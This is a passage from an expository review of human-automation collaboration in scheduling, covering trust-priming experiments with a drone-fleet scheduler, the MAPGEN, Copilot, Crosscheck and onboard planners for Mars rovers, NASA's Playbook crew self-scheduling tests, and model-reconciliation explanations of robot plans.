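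Rejecting a schedule may not help if the next one repeats the fault. A scheduler that neglects the far side of the map will probably neglect it again 30 seconds later, so a person could reject one schedule after another without getting the area searched. Placing one search task there addresses the cause. In this simulator, people could therefore often do more good by correcting the scheduler's inputs than by inspecting each schedule.

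An earlier experiment, which Clare reanalysed, fits this account. Thirty people flew two 20-minute missions each, and the button flashed whenever a new schedule scored at least 5 percent better than the current one. Clare compared the 11 missions that covered the map best with the 26 that covered it worst. In the best missions, people placed more search tasks and spent less time evaluating new schedules. They also replanned more often, which seems to contradict the 2010 finding. The results may differ because of how long people took to evaluate each schedule, or because the button prompted them only when a schedule was noticeably better. Quick, skilled people may also do more of everything, which this comparison cannot rule out.

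People in the best missions were less satisfied with the scheduler's plans than people in the worst. Clare treated satisfaction as a stand-in for trust and hypothesized that good operators lower their trust to a suitable level early, notice what the scheduler does poorly and step in. If so, lowering people's trust before they start could improve performance.

### Praise and criticism before the mission

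Clare's 2013 experiment tested this with 48 MIT students and researchers, whose average age was 23. After a tutorial, 16 read six real comments from earlier users who praised the scheduler as fast, smart and easy to use. Another 16 read six comments from users who complained about poor decisions and being unable to assign tasks by hand. The remaining 16 read no comments. Influencing expectations this way is called priming. Clare had used a computer model of the operator and scheduler to predict coverage of 68.6 percent after criticism, 62.7 percent without priming and 60.3 percent after praise.

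After a practice mission, people who had read praise of the scheduler rated their trust in it 13.8 percent higher than people who had read neither praise nor criticism, and 20.7 percent higher than those who had read criticism. The difference lasted through the two missions but had faded by a final questionnaire. People who had read criticism did not trust the scheduler detectably less than those who had read neither. Clare suggests that people will raise their trust in a system because of what they hear about it, but need to see it fail before they lower their trust.

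Map coverage, the main measure of performance, did not differ among the three groups (p = 0.984), but the rate of weapons mistakes did. People who had read criticism destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it in 11 of their 32 missions, compared with 3 of 64 missions in the other two groups. Each person flew two missions, so a few careless people could account for part of the difference.

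Clare's preferred explanation is that criticism of the scheduler left people with less spare attention, so they missed or misread a rule. The criticism group took 61 percent longer than the praise group to answer a chat question in the fifth minute and 46 percent longer in the eleventh. The groups did not differ on three other measures of spare attention. If this explanation is right, distrust of the schedules led to mistakes in a separate task, which the next replan could not undo.

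The comments were also an imprecise way to adjust trust, because they described the scheduler as good or bad without identifying which parts of its work to doubt. A trainee who hears only that the scheduler makes poor decisions has reason to worry about every schedule. It would be more useful to hear that the vehicles tend to neglect distant areas, because the trainee would then know where to place a search task.

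The experiment also tried to raise people's expectations during the mission. A graph compared their coverage so far with a red line, which they had been told was the average of earlier users. The line came from an earlier group of high performers for half of them, ending at 76.6 percent, and from low performers for the rest, ending at 53.2 percent. Clare expected the high line to make people intervene more, but coverage did not differ between the two groups. People who saw the high line rated their confidence 30 percent lower after the mission, and 79 percent of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the low line.

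### Whether gamers trusted the scheduler too much

This experiment is best known for the claim that people who play video games are more inclined to overtrust automation. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) write that lowering gamers' initial trust improved performance by 10 percent compared with gamers primed to trust more. They add that the change in trust had "a substantial impact on system performance".

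Clare's fuller account shows that the 10 percent figure comes from only 11 people. Of the 18 participants who played games at least weekly, five had read criticism and covered 66.0 percent of the map on average, while six had read praise and covered 59.6 percent. This was close to the model's prediction, and the behaviour fits too, since the gamers who had read criticism replanned more often and placed more search tasks. But the difference in coverage was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), and the tests appear to treat the 11 people's 22 missions as independent, which overstates the evidence. Neither group differed significantly from the seven unprimed gamers.

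Clare had predicted the direction of the effect, but for all participants. He looked at gamers separately after finding that they were less busy during missions and were unevenly spread between the high and low red lines. A difference that appears in one subgroup but not in the whole sample needs a new experiment to confirm it.

It is also unclear whether gamers trusted the scheduler too much. They began with more trust in it than the others, but their trust later fell to the others' level. The most direct sign of overtrust would be worse results, but how often people played had almost no correlation with how much of the map they covered (0.008). Gamers also tracked targets for slightly more of the time and seemed to work the screen faster. In the 2010 experiment, people with video-game experience had followed the scheduler's prompts more than others did, and Cummings and colleagues attributed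 their better performance to this.

The 2015 paper suggests priming gamers during training and then regularly during missions. That would be risky until someone checks whether repeated criticism also leads gamers to wrongly destroy more targets. Clare found no significant difference in such mistakes between the priming groups among gamers, but gamers flew only five of the missions in which a target was wrongly destroyed.

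## Planning a day's work for the Mars rovers

Unlike Clare's volunteers, who had seconds to look at a schedule and didn't have to defend it, the people who plan a Mars rover's day have hours and must justify the plan to colleagues. In 2004, NASA gave the teams for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity a planner called MAPGEN. The Perseverance team has used a scheduler on the ground since the rover landed in 2021, and another on the rover itself since 2023. The accounts of how people worked with these tools come mostly from the engineers who built them. They describe real missions, but they don't include a control group doing the same work without the tool, and they often give no counts.

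### Building a plan with MAPGEN

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the rovers' daily planning routine. Each rover needed new instructions every sol, or Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. The ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose the next activities and prepare the commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover had time and energy for, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. A team member called the Tactical Activity Planner, or TAP, used MAPGEN to turn these requests into a timed plan. The TAP then presented the plan at an approval meeting, answered criticism from scientists and engineers, and signed off on it.

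The builders chose mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program both propose and change parts of one plan. The TAP decided what to plan next and judged the result, while MAPGEN kept the plan valid in the background. The builders rejected a program that takes in goals and returns a finished plan because, in early tests, TAPs under time pressure found such plans too hard to analyse. The builders also could not write down everything that made a plan good, such as which cuts would hurt the scientists least.

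MAPGEN prevented users from breaking a rule, whereas the older plan editor on which its builders based its screen could only report the broken rule afterwards. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, in *MAPGEN*, give the example of a picture that the rover has to take between 10:10 and 10:30. If a user tries to drag the picture past 10:30 in the plan, it stops moving.

To do this, the program kept a range of possible times for each activity as well as the time on the screen. Suppose a plan has three pictures of the sky at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00. They must be at least 30 minutes apart, and the last must start by 11:15. Working backward from 11:15, the program calculates that the second picture can start no later than 10:45 and the first no later than 10:15. If the TAP drags the first to 10:10, the program moves the others to 10:40 and 11:10. The program displayed the valid times closest to those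 the TAP had before, so the TAP's earlier changes survived unless they broke a constraint or the TAP revised them.

The planner itself imposed some limits on the order of activities. For example, the rover may not move its arm while driving, so the planner had to put one activity before the other, even when either order would do. If the TAP dragged one toward the other, the program kept the order and pushed the second activity along. A "super-move" let the TAP reverse the order. The program took the activity out of the plan and looked for a valid place near where the TAP dropped it. If it found none, Bresina and colleagues write, the plan stayed as it was.

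### Why TAPs rarely asked for a whole plan

TAPs could choose how much planning to hand over to the planner. The "plan all" command built an entire plan in one step, with close to the maximum number of observations, but TAPs rarely used it. The plans had no structure that a person could easily follow, so TAPs had trouble explaining them at the approval meeting. The plans also often failed to fully meet preferences that nobody had put in the planning model. The builders give both reasons without saying which mattered more. A good explanation would have made the structure clearer, but it could not have supplied the missing preferences.

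TAPs more often used "plan selected goals", which added a few observations to an existing plan. They could also suggest a time for a single activity, and the program placed the activity as close to that time as it could. Adding observations a few at a time produced a plan similar to the one from "plan all", so much of the benefit seems to have come from watching the plan grow and adjusting it along the way. The pilots who drew their routes leg by leg benefited in a similar way when they noticed how close one leg came to a storm. Working in small steps also gave TAPs a complete plan at almost any time, which helps with a fixed deadline even if no one understands the plan better.

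MAPGEN could leave an activity out of the plan even if it would have fitted. The planner had to respond quickly, so it limited how much effort it put into placing each activity, with the limit depending on the activity's priority. If it reached the limit before finding a place for the activity, it left the activity out.

### Refusals that TAPs could not read

Bresina and colleagues say their clearest lesson was that the planner needed to give better explanations, above all when it could not insert an activity or move one past a limit. In the sky-picture example, the first picture cannot be moved past 10:15 because the third has a deadline. That is easy to work out with three pictures, but in a full plan the cause could be many activities away.

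MAPGEN could display a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which could not all hold together but could if the user removed any one of them. TAPs found this useful when editing constraints but ignored it when building plans. During planning, only the developers used it, to debug the program. A set could contain hundreds of constraints. If the length of an activity mattered to the conflict, the set included all the smaller steps that determined that length. The set could also extend across large parts of the plan through the planner's ordering choices, which the TAP had never seen.

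The builders tried to shorten these sets by replacing the smaller steps with a single duration, then merging chains of durations and scientists' requirements that the TAP should already know. This typically made a set ten times shorter, so a set of 300 constraints would still leave about 30 items to read. They also considered summarizing the planner's ordering choices and letting the user expand any part of the summary. The paper reports how much shorter the sets became, but not whether TAPs could use them.

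TAPs also had too little control over the planner. They could require an instrument reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not say that they preferred noon. They could not protect part of a plan from changes, or work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. They would have liked to ask what they had to remove to make room for a longer drive. These complaints come from watching people at work, which is good evidence that the problems were real, but the paper does not report how often each one occurred or how much science was lost as a result. Ai-Chang and colleagues state that MAPGEN enabled engineers to plan more science in less time than they could have without it, but give no comparison. The crew scheduling experiments in the next section measure how people perform when they rearrange a timeline themselves.

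### How Perseverance's scheduler leaves an activity out

For Curiosity, the rover that landed in 2012, planners again built schedules by hand. Perseverance landed in February 2021 with a ground scheduler called Copilot. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, explain how it works. Copilot takes the activities one at a time, in order of priority, and does the following for each:

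1. It works out which times each constraint allows, for example when the arm is free or when a required earlier activity has finished.
2. It keeps only the times that all these constraints allow. If there are none, it leaves the activity out.
3. It looks among those times for one with enough battery charge and electrical power, and with room for any waking, sleeping and heating that the activity needs. If it finds one, it places the activity there, and otherwise it leaves the activity out.

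Copilot never moves or removes an activity once it has placed it, unlike the van's planner in the first section, which backtracked when it reached a closed gate. The designers gave Copilot the same core method as the scheduler they intended for the rover, so that people could get used to it. The rover's scheduler has to be simple because it runs several thousand times slower on the rover than on an ordinary laptop.

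At first, people still set the times of the activities, and Copilot added only the rover's waking, sleeping and heating (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*).

Suppose Copilot has to schedule three one-hour activities. The battery is at 60 percent at 10:00 and must not fall below 40 percent. It gains 5 percentage points for every hour the rover sleeps. The table gives the change in charge during each activity, including the energy used for heating and for keeping the rover awake.

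| Activity | Priority | Allowed start | Change in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill a rock | 1 | 10:00 to 13:00 | −12 points |
| Film the sky | 2 | 11:00 only | −6 points |
| Photograph the landscape | 3 | 11:00 to 12:00 | −5 points |

Copilot puts the drilling at 10:00, the earliest allowed time, which brings the battery down to 48 percent by 11:00. Filming brings it down to 42 percent by 12:00. Filming and photographing use the same camera, so the only remaining start time for the photograph is 12:00. Taking the photograph then would bring the battery down to 37 percent, so Copilot leaves it out.

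All three activities would fit if the drilling waited until 13:00. The rover would sleep until 11:00, when its charge would be 65 percent, and the charge would then fall to 59, 54 and finally 42 percent. Copilot cannot find this schedule because it fixes the drilling at 10:00 before it tries to schedule the photograph.

### What Crosscheck shows

Agrawal and colleagues point out that when a scheduler puts an activity at a bad time, a person can usually work out from the schedule which constraint is missing. When the scheduler leaves an activity out, the person has much less information to work from. The team's tool, Crosscheck, therefore shows the schedule at each step. Clicking on an activity that the scheduler failed to place brings up the times that each constraint allowed and a note on the cause.

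For the photograph, the note would give the minimum charge as the reason. The user could then click on the energy graph to list the activities that had used energy by that time, largest first. Drilling would be at the top with 12 points, followed by filming with 6. Only the filming has a fixed time, so the user could change the drilling's earliest start to 13:00 and run Copilot again.

Crosscheck also finds the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits. It reruns the scheduler with the failed activity and only some of the activities before it, halving the search range each time. With 64 steps to search, this takes about six runs. In the example, the photograph still fits at 11:00 if Copilot has placed only the drilling, but not once it has also placed the filming. Crosscheck would therefore single out the filming, even though the remedy is to move the drilling,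 so the user also needs the energy list.

Sometimes the constraints conflict regardless of energy. If the photograph had to start by 11:30, the camera would not be free in time. Crosscheck checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops once it finds a combination that leaves no possible time. Here it would report the start time and the camera. In realistic plans, no such combination contained more than three constraints. The user still has to know which constraint can change. A science planner can often widen the allowed start times but cannot make an instrument work without its camera.

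Crosscheck's explanations are much shorter than MAPGEN's, partly because Crosscheck treats as fixed the activities that Copilot has already placed, so it does not have to trace why the filming is at 11:00. But the explanation then covers only why this run left out the photograph, and the user could wrongly conclude that the three activities cannot fit into one day. Checking whether they can fit requires computing conflicts over whole plans, which a later section covers.

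Science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions before the landing. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners could usually tell what to change from the notes alone. Some terms were unfamiliar, and the planners needed to know that Copilot works in priority order to understand the whole display. The energy list could also mislead them, because it included activities from before the battery was last full, which no longer affected the charge. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that both tools were part of the ground system by March 2021. The sessions and the later use suggest that people found Crosscheck helpful, but nobody compared their repairs with and without it.

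### Approving a plan whose times can change

Rover planners traditionally gave each activity a fixed start time and a generous duration. On average, activities on Curiosity took 28 percent less time than predicted, and the rover then had to wait for the next start time. Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has carried an automated planner that adjusts the times on Mars. People still choose the activities and set the limits on when each may run.

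The onboard planner revises the schedule at regular intervals and whenever an activity fails or ends early or late. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports an average of about 16 scheduling runs per sol and a maximum of 55. The team on Earth can't review these schedules before the rover acts on them, so it has to judge whether the limits will produce an acceptable day even if events don't go as predicted.

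*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team originally planned to simulate the many ways a day could go and prevent the bad ones. In practice, the team simulates the most likely case and deals with problems as they arise. The constraints usually leave little room for surprises, and the rover has other protections against faults. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that later rebuilds the plan with the activities' actual times.

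### How the operations team came to rely on it

The engineers completed 182 test cases and logged 59 problems with the onboard planner. They also had about 500 sols of plans that had already run on Mars, which they converted for the new planner. In the first trial on the rover, in 2023, the planner was in control for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. The next trial added communication, sleep and heating. In the last trial, the planner ran a full sol of real work.

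*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the team prepared staff for the new planner. More than 150 people took part in the seven-session training. In August 2023, the team rehearsed with normal staffing and deadlines, using a test vehicle on Earth. After the planner's launch, a specialist in it joined the daily work for about six months.

The first version let activities start earlier or later but kept their order. The ground software added constraints to every plan to limit how far times could move, and Connell and colleagues judge that the trust this built was worth the extra development. The team also agreed on reasons for going back to the old method, which Hazelrig and colleagues say included planning shifts that remained too long and any sign of trouble with heating. Later releases allowed the planner to reorder activities, start drives earlier and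 add optional activities when there was time and energy to spare.

According to Waldram, operators came to trust the planner once they were used to constraints, developers had checked the ground model and the savings in time and energy had appeared. The talks cite the planner's continued use and low number of anomalies as signs of that trust. Continued use shows that operators relied on the planner, but trust was not the only reason, since Waldram notes that falling back on the old method would have meant maintaining two sets of tools and procedures. The low number of anomalies is good evidence that the planner works, but it does not show whether operators would recognise a bad plan.

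By March 2025, the team had filed 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. Six involved activities that failed, and none made the team stop using the planner. The team found many more of the problems on the ground than on the rover.

Some of the planner's behaviour surprised experienced operators. Hazelrig and colleagues write that people might expect it to choose times that reduce heating or time awake, but it usually starts an activity as early as the limits allow. This is why the drilling in the example was at 10:00. The team taught operators to expect early starts and built a ground tool that chooses better times within their limits. Workarounds in the heating software were harder to explain because operators could not see them, and the rover sometimes seemed to disobey the laws of physics.

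The mission also had three different power models, which the team had not reconciled by March 2025. The ground model tends to underestimate how much energy the rover will have. A Crosscheck note that lists the battery as the cause of a problem can therefore be correct under the model but underestimate the energy the rover will actually have. To compensate, the team marks some activities as optional, which keeps them out of the ground model's energy count. The landscape photograph could run as an optional activity on a day when the drilling finished early. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7 percent to the planned work.

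By 25 September 2025, the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. The team had returned to the old method only for special cases, such as software updates and the period when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance was still driving in February 2026. The planner was probably still in use then, but the September figures are the latest direct evidence. In December 2025, the mission also tested generative AI for planning the rover's route across the terrain (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*), which is a separate task from the onboard planner's job of deciding when the rover drives.

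## Novices rearranging spaceflight timelines

On Perseverance, a program schedules activities and specialists on Earth check the results. NASA has also tested having astronauts who are not trained schedulers set the times while a program checks their work.

Ground specialists called Ops Planners take weeks to build a timeline for each astronaut on the International Space Station, precise to five minutes. According to *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test* (Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues, 2019), changing a day that is less than six days away requires a formal request, which every control centre that supports the station has to approve. If a problem comes up during the day, the crew can talk it over with the ground at once.

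A crew near Mars could not get a quick answer from planners on Earth. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between the planets, depending on their positions, so a question and its answer take roughly 6 to 44 minutes even if the planners reply immediately. This delay hardly matters for tomorrow's timeline, but an astronaut whose repair job is running late may need to decide what to do next before an answer can arrive.

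A team at NASA's Ames Research Center developed Playbook, a web-based program that runs on a tablet, so that crews could make such changes themselves. Each crew member has a row, and each activity is a coloured block whose length shows how long it takes. Users can drag activities marked with a white dot along a row or add new ones from a list.

### What the display marks

The activities come with constraints, which are of four main kinds:

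- a time window, such as starting no earlier than 9:00 and ending by 10:30
- a resource that has to be available, such as a radio link
- a piece of equipment that two people cannot use at once, such as a treadmill
- an order, such as one activity before another

Unlike MAPGEN, Playbook lets users drop an activity anywhere. If the activity breaks a constraint, Playbook outlines it in red. It also flags overlapping activities. These warnings are called violation markers. Playbook can also show "No-Go Zones", grey shading over the times when the selected activity would break a constraint.

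### The effect of more constraints

In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (Marquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2021), 15 novices filled the gaps in partly empty timelines. *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity* (Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues, 2022) reports on the same 15 people and on 16 others who had to fit new high-priority activities into a full timeline by moving or removing existing ones. Everyone did one problem without constraints and eight with them. In each of the eight, either 33 or 66 percent of the activities had a constraint, and all the constraints were of the same kind. There was never enough time for every activity, so people had to prioritize and leave some out.

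Both the number and the kind of constraints affected how long people took, how many mistakes they made and the workload they reported. More constraints generally meant more time and more violations. Marquez and colleagues suggest that novices may cope with a few constraints about as well as with none. However, people seem to have done the problem without constraints first, so lack of practice may have made that problem look harder than it was.

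No kind of constraint was the worst on every measure, so Karasinski and colleagues combined time, violations, overlaps and workload with two measures of the finished timeline: the time left empty and the activities left out. The table ranks the nine problems, with 1 as the hardest.

| Kind of constraint | Filling gaps, 66% | Filling gaps, 33% | Rearranging, 66% | Rearranging, 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
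| Time window | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Shared equipment | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Order | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Required resource | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| None | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Some of these ranks are nearly tied, such as fourth, fifth and sixth for filling gaps. But time windows and shared equipment were clearly hard for both groups when there were many of these constraints. Order constraints caused little trouble in rearranging, probably because people moved the two linked activities together.

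The finished timelines were better than one might expect from the mistakes people made along the way. In 226 of the 248 trials with constraints, people left out only low-priority activities. They usually left out three or four activities, while the best possible timeline left out two. After accounting for priorities, the number of constraints had no detectable effect on this result, although it did affect how much time people left empty. Extra constraints therefore seem mostly to have made novices spend more time and effort.

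Karasinski and colleagues also hoped to predict which days a crew could safely reschedule. They wrote a program that built timelines by making random choices, ran it 10,000 times on each problem and used the results to rank the problems by difficulty. When the task was to fill gaps, the same three problems were hardest for the program and for people. When the task was to rearrange a timeline, the problem with many time windows was the second hardest for people but the easiest for the program. The method is therefore not yet a good predictor of how hard rearranging is, which is the task a crew would face when a day goes wrong.

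### When one repair breaks another rule

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have the morning schedule below, and Ana still has to fit in a run. Every activity takes an hour, and the calls cannot move.

| | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Call with Earth | Blood test | Free |
| Ben | Call with Earth | Filter change | Run |
| Cleo | Call with Earth | Free | Cleaning |

There is one treadmill. There is also one vacuum cleaner, which both the filter change and the cleaning require. Ana has to run after her blood test. When she selects her run, the whole morning is a No-Go Zone, because the test ends at 11:00 and Ben has the treadmill from then until noon. Yet the run does fit:

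1. Ana puts her run at 11:00, where it clashes with Ben's run over the treadmill.
2. She moves Ben's run to 10:00, where it overlaps his filter change.
3. She moves the filter change to 11:00, where it clashes with Cleo's cleaning over the vacuum cleaner.
4. She moves the cleaning to 10:00, and the timeline has no violations.

Each of the first three moves leaves exactly one rule broken, so someone who keeps only moves that reduce the number of violations would give up at the second step. The grey shading correctly shows that no single move of Ana's run will work, but not that moving three other activities would make room at 11:00. Leaving out the run would clear the display much faster.

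Between December 2016 and July 2017, an astronaut on the space station used Playbook in five sessions. She had received an hour of training on the ground several months before the flight. In the last two sessions, she planned her own entire day. She could not produce a timeline without violations in the fourth session, but did so in the fifth.

Marquez and colleagues attribute the failure in the station test to the display. The solution required moving several activities, so one activity appeared to have no permitted time. In *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning*, Zheng, Shelat and Marquez (2023) add that the astronaut partly blamed not understanding the reasons for the constraints, which Playbook did not then describe.

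The two explanations suggest different remedies. A note that Ben has the treadmill until noon would show Ana which activity to move next, which the shading does not. She would still have to follow the chain through the filter change and the cleaning, and a station timeline has hundreds of constraints. For long chains, software that works out several moves at once would probably help more. One failed session cannot show which difficulty mattered more, and neither can the laboratory problems, because none of them mixed different kinds of constraint.

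### What a violation marker cannot catch

In the repaired timeline, Ana gets on the treadmill as soon as she has given blood. If her doctor wants her to rest for an hour first but nobody has put that rule in the planning model, the timeline will have no red marks.

On the station, the Ops Planners entered as many of the constraints as they could, but the planning software did not fully cover them all. Ground staff also insisted on reviewing the astronaut's timeline before she followed it, so she had to plan at least two days ahead to give them time to approve the change. A crew near Mars could send the next day's plan to Earth for the same kind of review, but not a change that takes effect in ten minutes. A constraint missing from the software is therefore more dangerous for such last-minute changes.

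The markers also cover only constraints and overlaps. If Ben dropped the filter change to make room for something less important, the markers would not show it. People in the laboratory mostly got priorities right, but all their activities were labelled high, medium or low priority. The station astronaut also had a list of priorities that the flight director had approved. Neither test shows how well novices choose when they have to work out the priorities themselves.

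A marker can also be a false alarm if a rule is stricter than it needs to be. Newer versions of Playbook describe each broken constraint in simple language, but someone deciding whether an exception is safe also needs to know why the rule exists. If Ana knows only that the run must follow the blood test, she can't tell whether a short walk beforehand would spoil the result.

### Extra help in simulated missions

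NASA tests Playbook in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), an isolated mock spacecraft at the Johnson Space Center. Crews of four live there for 45 days on a simulated mission to Phobos, a moon of Mars, and their messages to the ground are delayed. An early evaluation, *Evaluation of Self-Scheduling Exercises Completed by Analog Crewmembers* (Gale, Yashar and colleagues, 2021), found that 30 minutes was enough for complex scheduling exercises. Crews finished faster and found the work easier when they did it together.

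Later crews tested No-Go Zones along with "Suggested Fixes", a feature that looks for activities Playbook could move to remove a violation and moves them if the user agrees. In HERA's sixth campaign, 16 people each scheduled one day for their whole crew, half of them with these aids. In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025) report that the people with aids finished 20 percent faster and made 33 percent fewer violations, but neither difference was statistically significant.

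That comparison also included only four crews, and only the last two had aids, so one unusually quick crew could account for much of the difference. The violation count also doesn't measure whether the timelines were better in other ways. A fix that moved Ana's run to a permitted time she disliked would still count as a success.

*Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) covers the seventh campaign, which reversed the order by giving the aids to the first two crews. Each person also scheduled two days instead of one. *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions*, by Shelat, Homer and colleagues, compares questionnaires from all 32 people in the two campaigns. On a scale from −3 to 3, people with the aids gave Playbook an average of 2.34 for dependability, compared with 1.73 from people without them (p = 0.018), and 2.28 for efficiency, compared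 with 1.78 (p = 0.033).

These results are encouraging but weak. Shelat and colleagues made seven such comparisons, and neither of these two results would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The tests also treated members of the same crew as independent, though they had lived and worked together for weeks. "Dependability" means roughly whether people felt in control of the program, so a high score does not show that they would notice a bad timeline. In *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling*, Marquez (2025) mentions a controlled laboratory experiment that could separate the effect of the aids from differences between crews. Data collection was still under way in January 2025.

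Marquez also gives preliminary figures showing that crews in the sixth campaign, without being asked, rescheduled about a quarter of the activities they were allowed to move. About half of these moved by 30 minutes or less, and about a sixth by five minutes or less. Some of the changes updated the timeline to match what the crew was already doing, as the station astronaut had also done unprompted. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a crew there that asked Earth about a 30-minute change would wait at least 44 minutes for an answer.

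## Explaining a search robot's plan by correcting the user's picture of the task

The astronaut who planned her own day on the space station partly blamed her trouble on not knowing the reasons for the constraints. A list of every reason would be too long to read, and she would already know much of it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed a way to pick out the few facts that a particular person is missing. Their program compares the planning model with a model of the task as that person sees it, and looks for differences that explain why the plan surprised them. They call this model reconciliation.

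### Two maps of one building

Suppose a robot in a damaged building has to reach a laboratory, and a commander outside follows it on a floor plan drawn before the accident. On the floor plan, a short corridor leads to the laboratory in 4 minutes and a long one in 12. The robot plans to take the long corridor, which looks like a mistake to the commander. But the robot's map differs from the floor plan in five ways:

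1. Rubble blocks the short corridor.
2. A fire door in the long corridor stands open, so that route takes 9 minutes instead of 12.
3. A storeroom wall has a hole in it, which would open a 7-minute route to the laboratory.
4. Rubble blocks the storeroom's far exit, so the robot cannot use that route.
5. A ceiling has fallen in an office on another floor.

Let Mᴿ be the planner's model, here the robot's map, and Mᴴ the person's model, here the floor plan. Write cost(p, M) for the cost of plan p according to model M, and best(M) for the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan is optimal in Mᴿ, where both numbers are 9. In Mᴴ, the plan costs 12 and the best plan costs 4. An explanation is a set of changes E, each of which makes Mᴴ agree with Mᴿ on one point, such that

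cost(p, Mᴴ + E) = best(Mᴴ + E)

Telling the commander that rubble blocks the short corridor is enough to explain the robot's plan. The plan still has a cost of 12 in the commander's model, but no other plan in that model now has a lower cost. The 2017 paper also allows partial explanations, which narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest possible cost in the commander's model without closing it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, defines an explanation as an update to the user's model that closes the gap.

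### How much to tell

Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation:

- A *model patch* gives every difference between the two models.
- A *plan patch* gives the differences that concern actions in the plan.
- A *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set of differences that makes the plan optimal in the person's model.
- A *minimally monotonic* explanation is the smallest set that keeps the plan optimal there whatever other differences the person learns about later.

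The table shows how many minutes each route takes in the commander's model after each explanation. A dash means the route looks impassable.

| What the commander learns | Short corridor | Storeroom | Long corridor | Does the robot's route look best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – | 12 | No |
| Fact 2 (plan patch) | 4 | – | 9 | No |
| Fact 1 (minimally complete) | – | – | 12 | Yes |
| Fact 1, and later fact 3 | – | 7 | 12 | No |
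| Facts 1 and 4 (minimally monotonic) | – | – | 12 | Yes, even after fact 3 |
| All five facts (model patch) | – | – | 9 | Yes |

The plan patch fails because it covers only the actions in the plan, and the reason for the plan lies in a corridor that the robot avoids. The minimally complete explanation works until the commander learns about the hole in the wall, which makes the storeroom look like a shortcut.

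The 2017 paper's own example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think that tucking the arm is a wasted step. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the step. But if they later find out that driving also requires a lowered body, the plan will look wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers the body. The minimally monotonic explanation is that driving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it. This leaves out the fact that driving requires a tucked arm, so a program cannot always get the lasting explanation by adding to the shorter one.

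To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from Mᴴ and tries single changes, then pairs, then larger sets. It works out the best plan after each change and stops when the robot's plan is optimal. To find a minimally monotonic explanation, it starts from Mᴿ and looks for the largest set of facts that it can safely leave out.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems by randomly deleting parts of the action descriptions to create the "person's" model. In block-stacking and rover problems with ten differences, the minimally complete explanation had one to three facts and the minimally monotonic one had one to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both had four or five facts, so there was little to leave out. Computing time rose steeply with the number of differences. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three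 differences and nearly two hours with ten.

### Students in the robot's place

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2019), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, tested these ideas in a mock search-and-rescue mission. In one experiment, 22 students played the robot. Each saw an up-to-date map with a planned route, next to a teammate's outdated map. They marked changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route would work and was the best available. Each student explained 12 routes. Ten students were told to use as little information as they could, while the other 12 had no such limit.

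Students without the limit mostly marked every difference, while most of those with it marked the smallest sufficient set. Few in either group marked only the differences along the route. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but the students did not, probably because, as the paper also suggests, the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry.

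The instructions had shown the students how to mark changes on a map, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would explain plans this way unprompted. Most students agreed that map changes were necessary to explain a route, but they were less sure that the changes were sufficient. Some added their own notes, for example comparing the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

### Judging the robot's route from outside

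In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw an outdated map, asked for the robot's route, and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. If unsure, they could pass or ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers also told them they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible.

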